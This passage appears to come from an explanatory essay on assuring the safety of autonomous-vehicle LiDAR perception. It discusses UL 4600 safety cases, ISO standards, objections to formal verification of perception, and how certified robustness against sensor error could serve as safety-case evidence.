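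UL 4600 is a separate standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard is built around a safety case, which sets out claims about the vehicle's safety with arguments and evidence for each. GlobalSpec lists misleading sensor data as within the standard's scope, which would include LiDAR spoofing. According to ANSI's description of the first edition, UL 4600 doesn't prescribe methods for producing most of the evidence. A manufacturer could therefore include a detector's certificate as evidence, but doesn't have to.

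Formal methods are better established in the standards for ordinary software. The online summary of ISO/IEC (2025), a draft specification on verifying AI systems, lists ISO 26262 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. Engineers can usually specify exactly what such software should do, but it is much harder to do this for a detector.

### Can anyone specify perception well enough to verify it?

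In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan argue that perception isn't suited to formal proof. A proof needs a precise specification, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or LiDAR points. They also doubt the value of proving robustness around individual inputs, because the size of the region around each input is arbitrary and engineers can't list all the inputs a vehicle will meet. They therefore find it unclear which claim in a safety case such a proof would support. Faster verifiers don't resolve this objection, because it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

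Supporters of formal methods can reply that a useful proof doesn't need a complete specification. It can establish that a particular car stays in the detector's output if no point moves by more than 2 cm, without a precise definition of what it means to find every car. ISO/IEC treats formal methods as a complement to statistical testing, since tests can demonstrate robustness but only formal analysis can prove it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise discusses safety cases that combine statistical evidence with robustness verification.

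Khlaaf and Ryan are right that no certificate supports the claim that a detector finds pedestrians in general. A certificate can support a narrower claim if the perturbation set is not arbitrary but comes from something measurable, such as a LiDAR manufacturer's guarantee that distance errors never exceed 2 cm. Nobody can list every input the detector will receive, but an engineer can take a large random sample of scenes. If a verifier certifies those scenes for errors of up to 2 cm, the engineer can argue that sensor error alone will rarely make the detector lose a car.

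Today's certificates for complete detectors are too small to cover even ordinary sensor error, since smoothing certifies shifts of only about 2 mm per point when every point in a scan moves. PAC verification may be a better fit because ordinary sensor error is largely random. A safety case could then rely on other evidence that the vehicle can withstand attackers.
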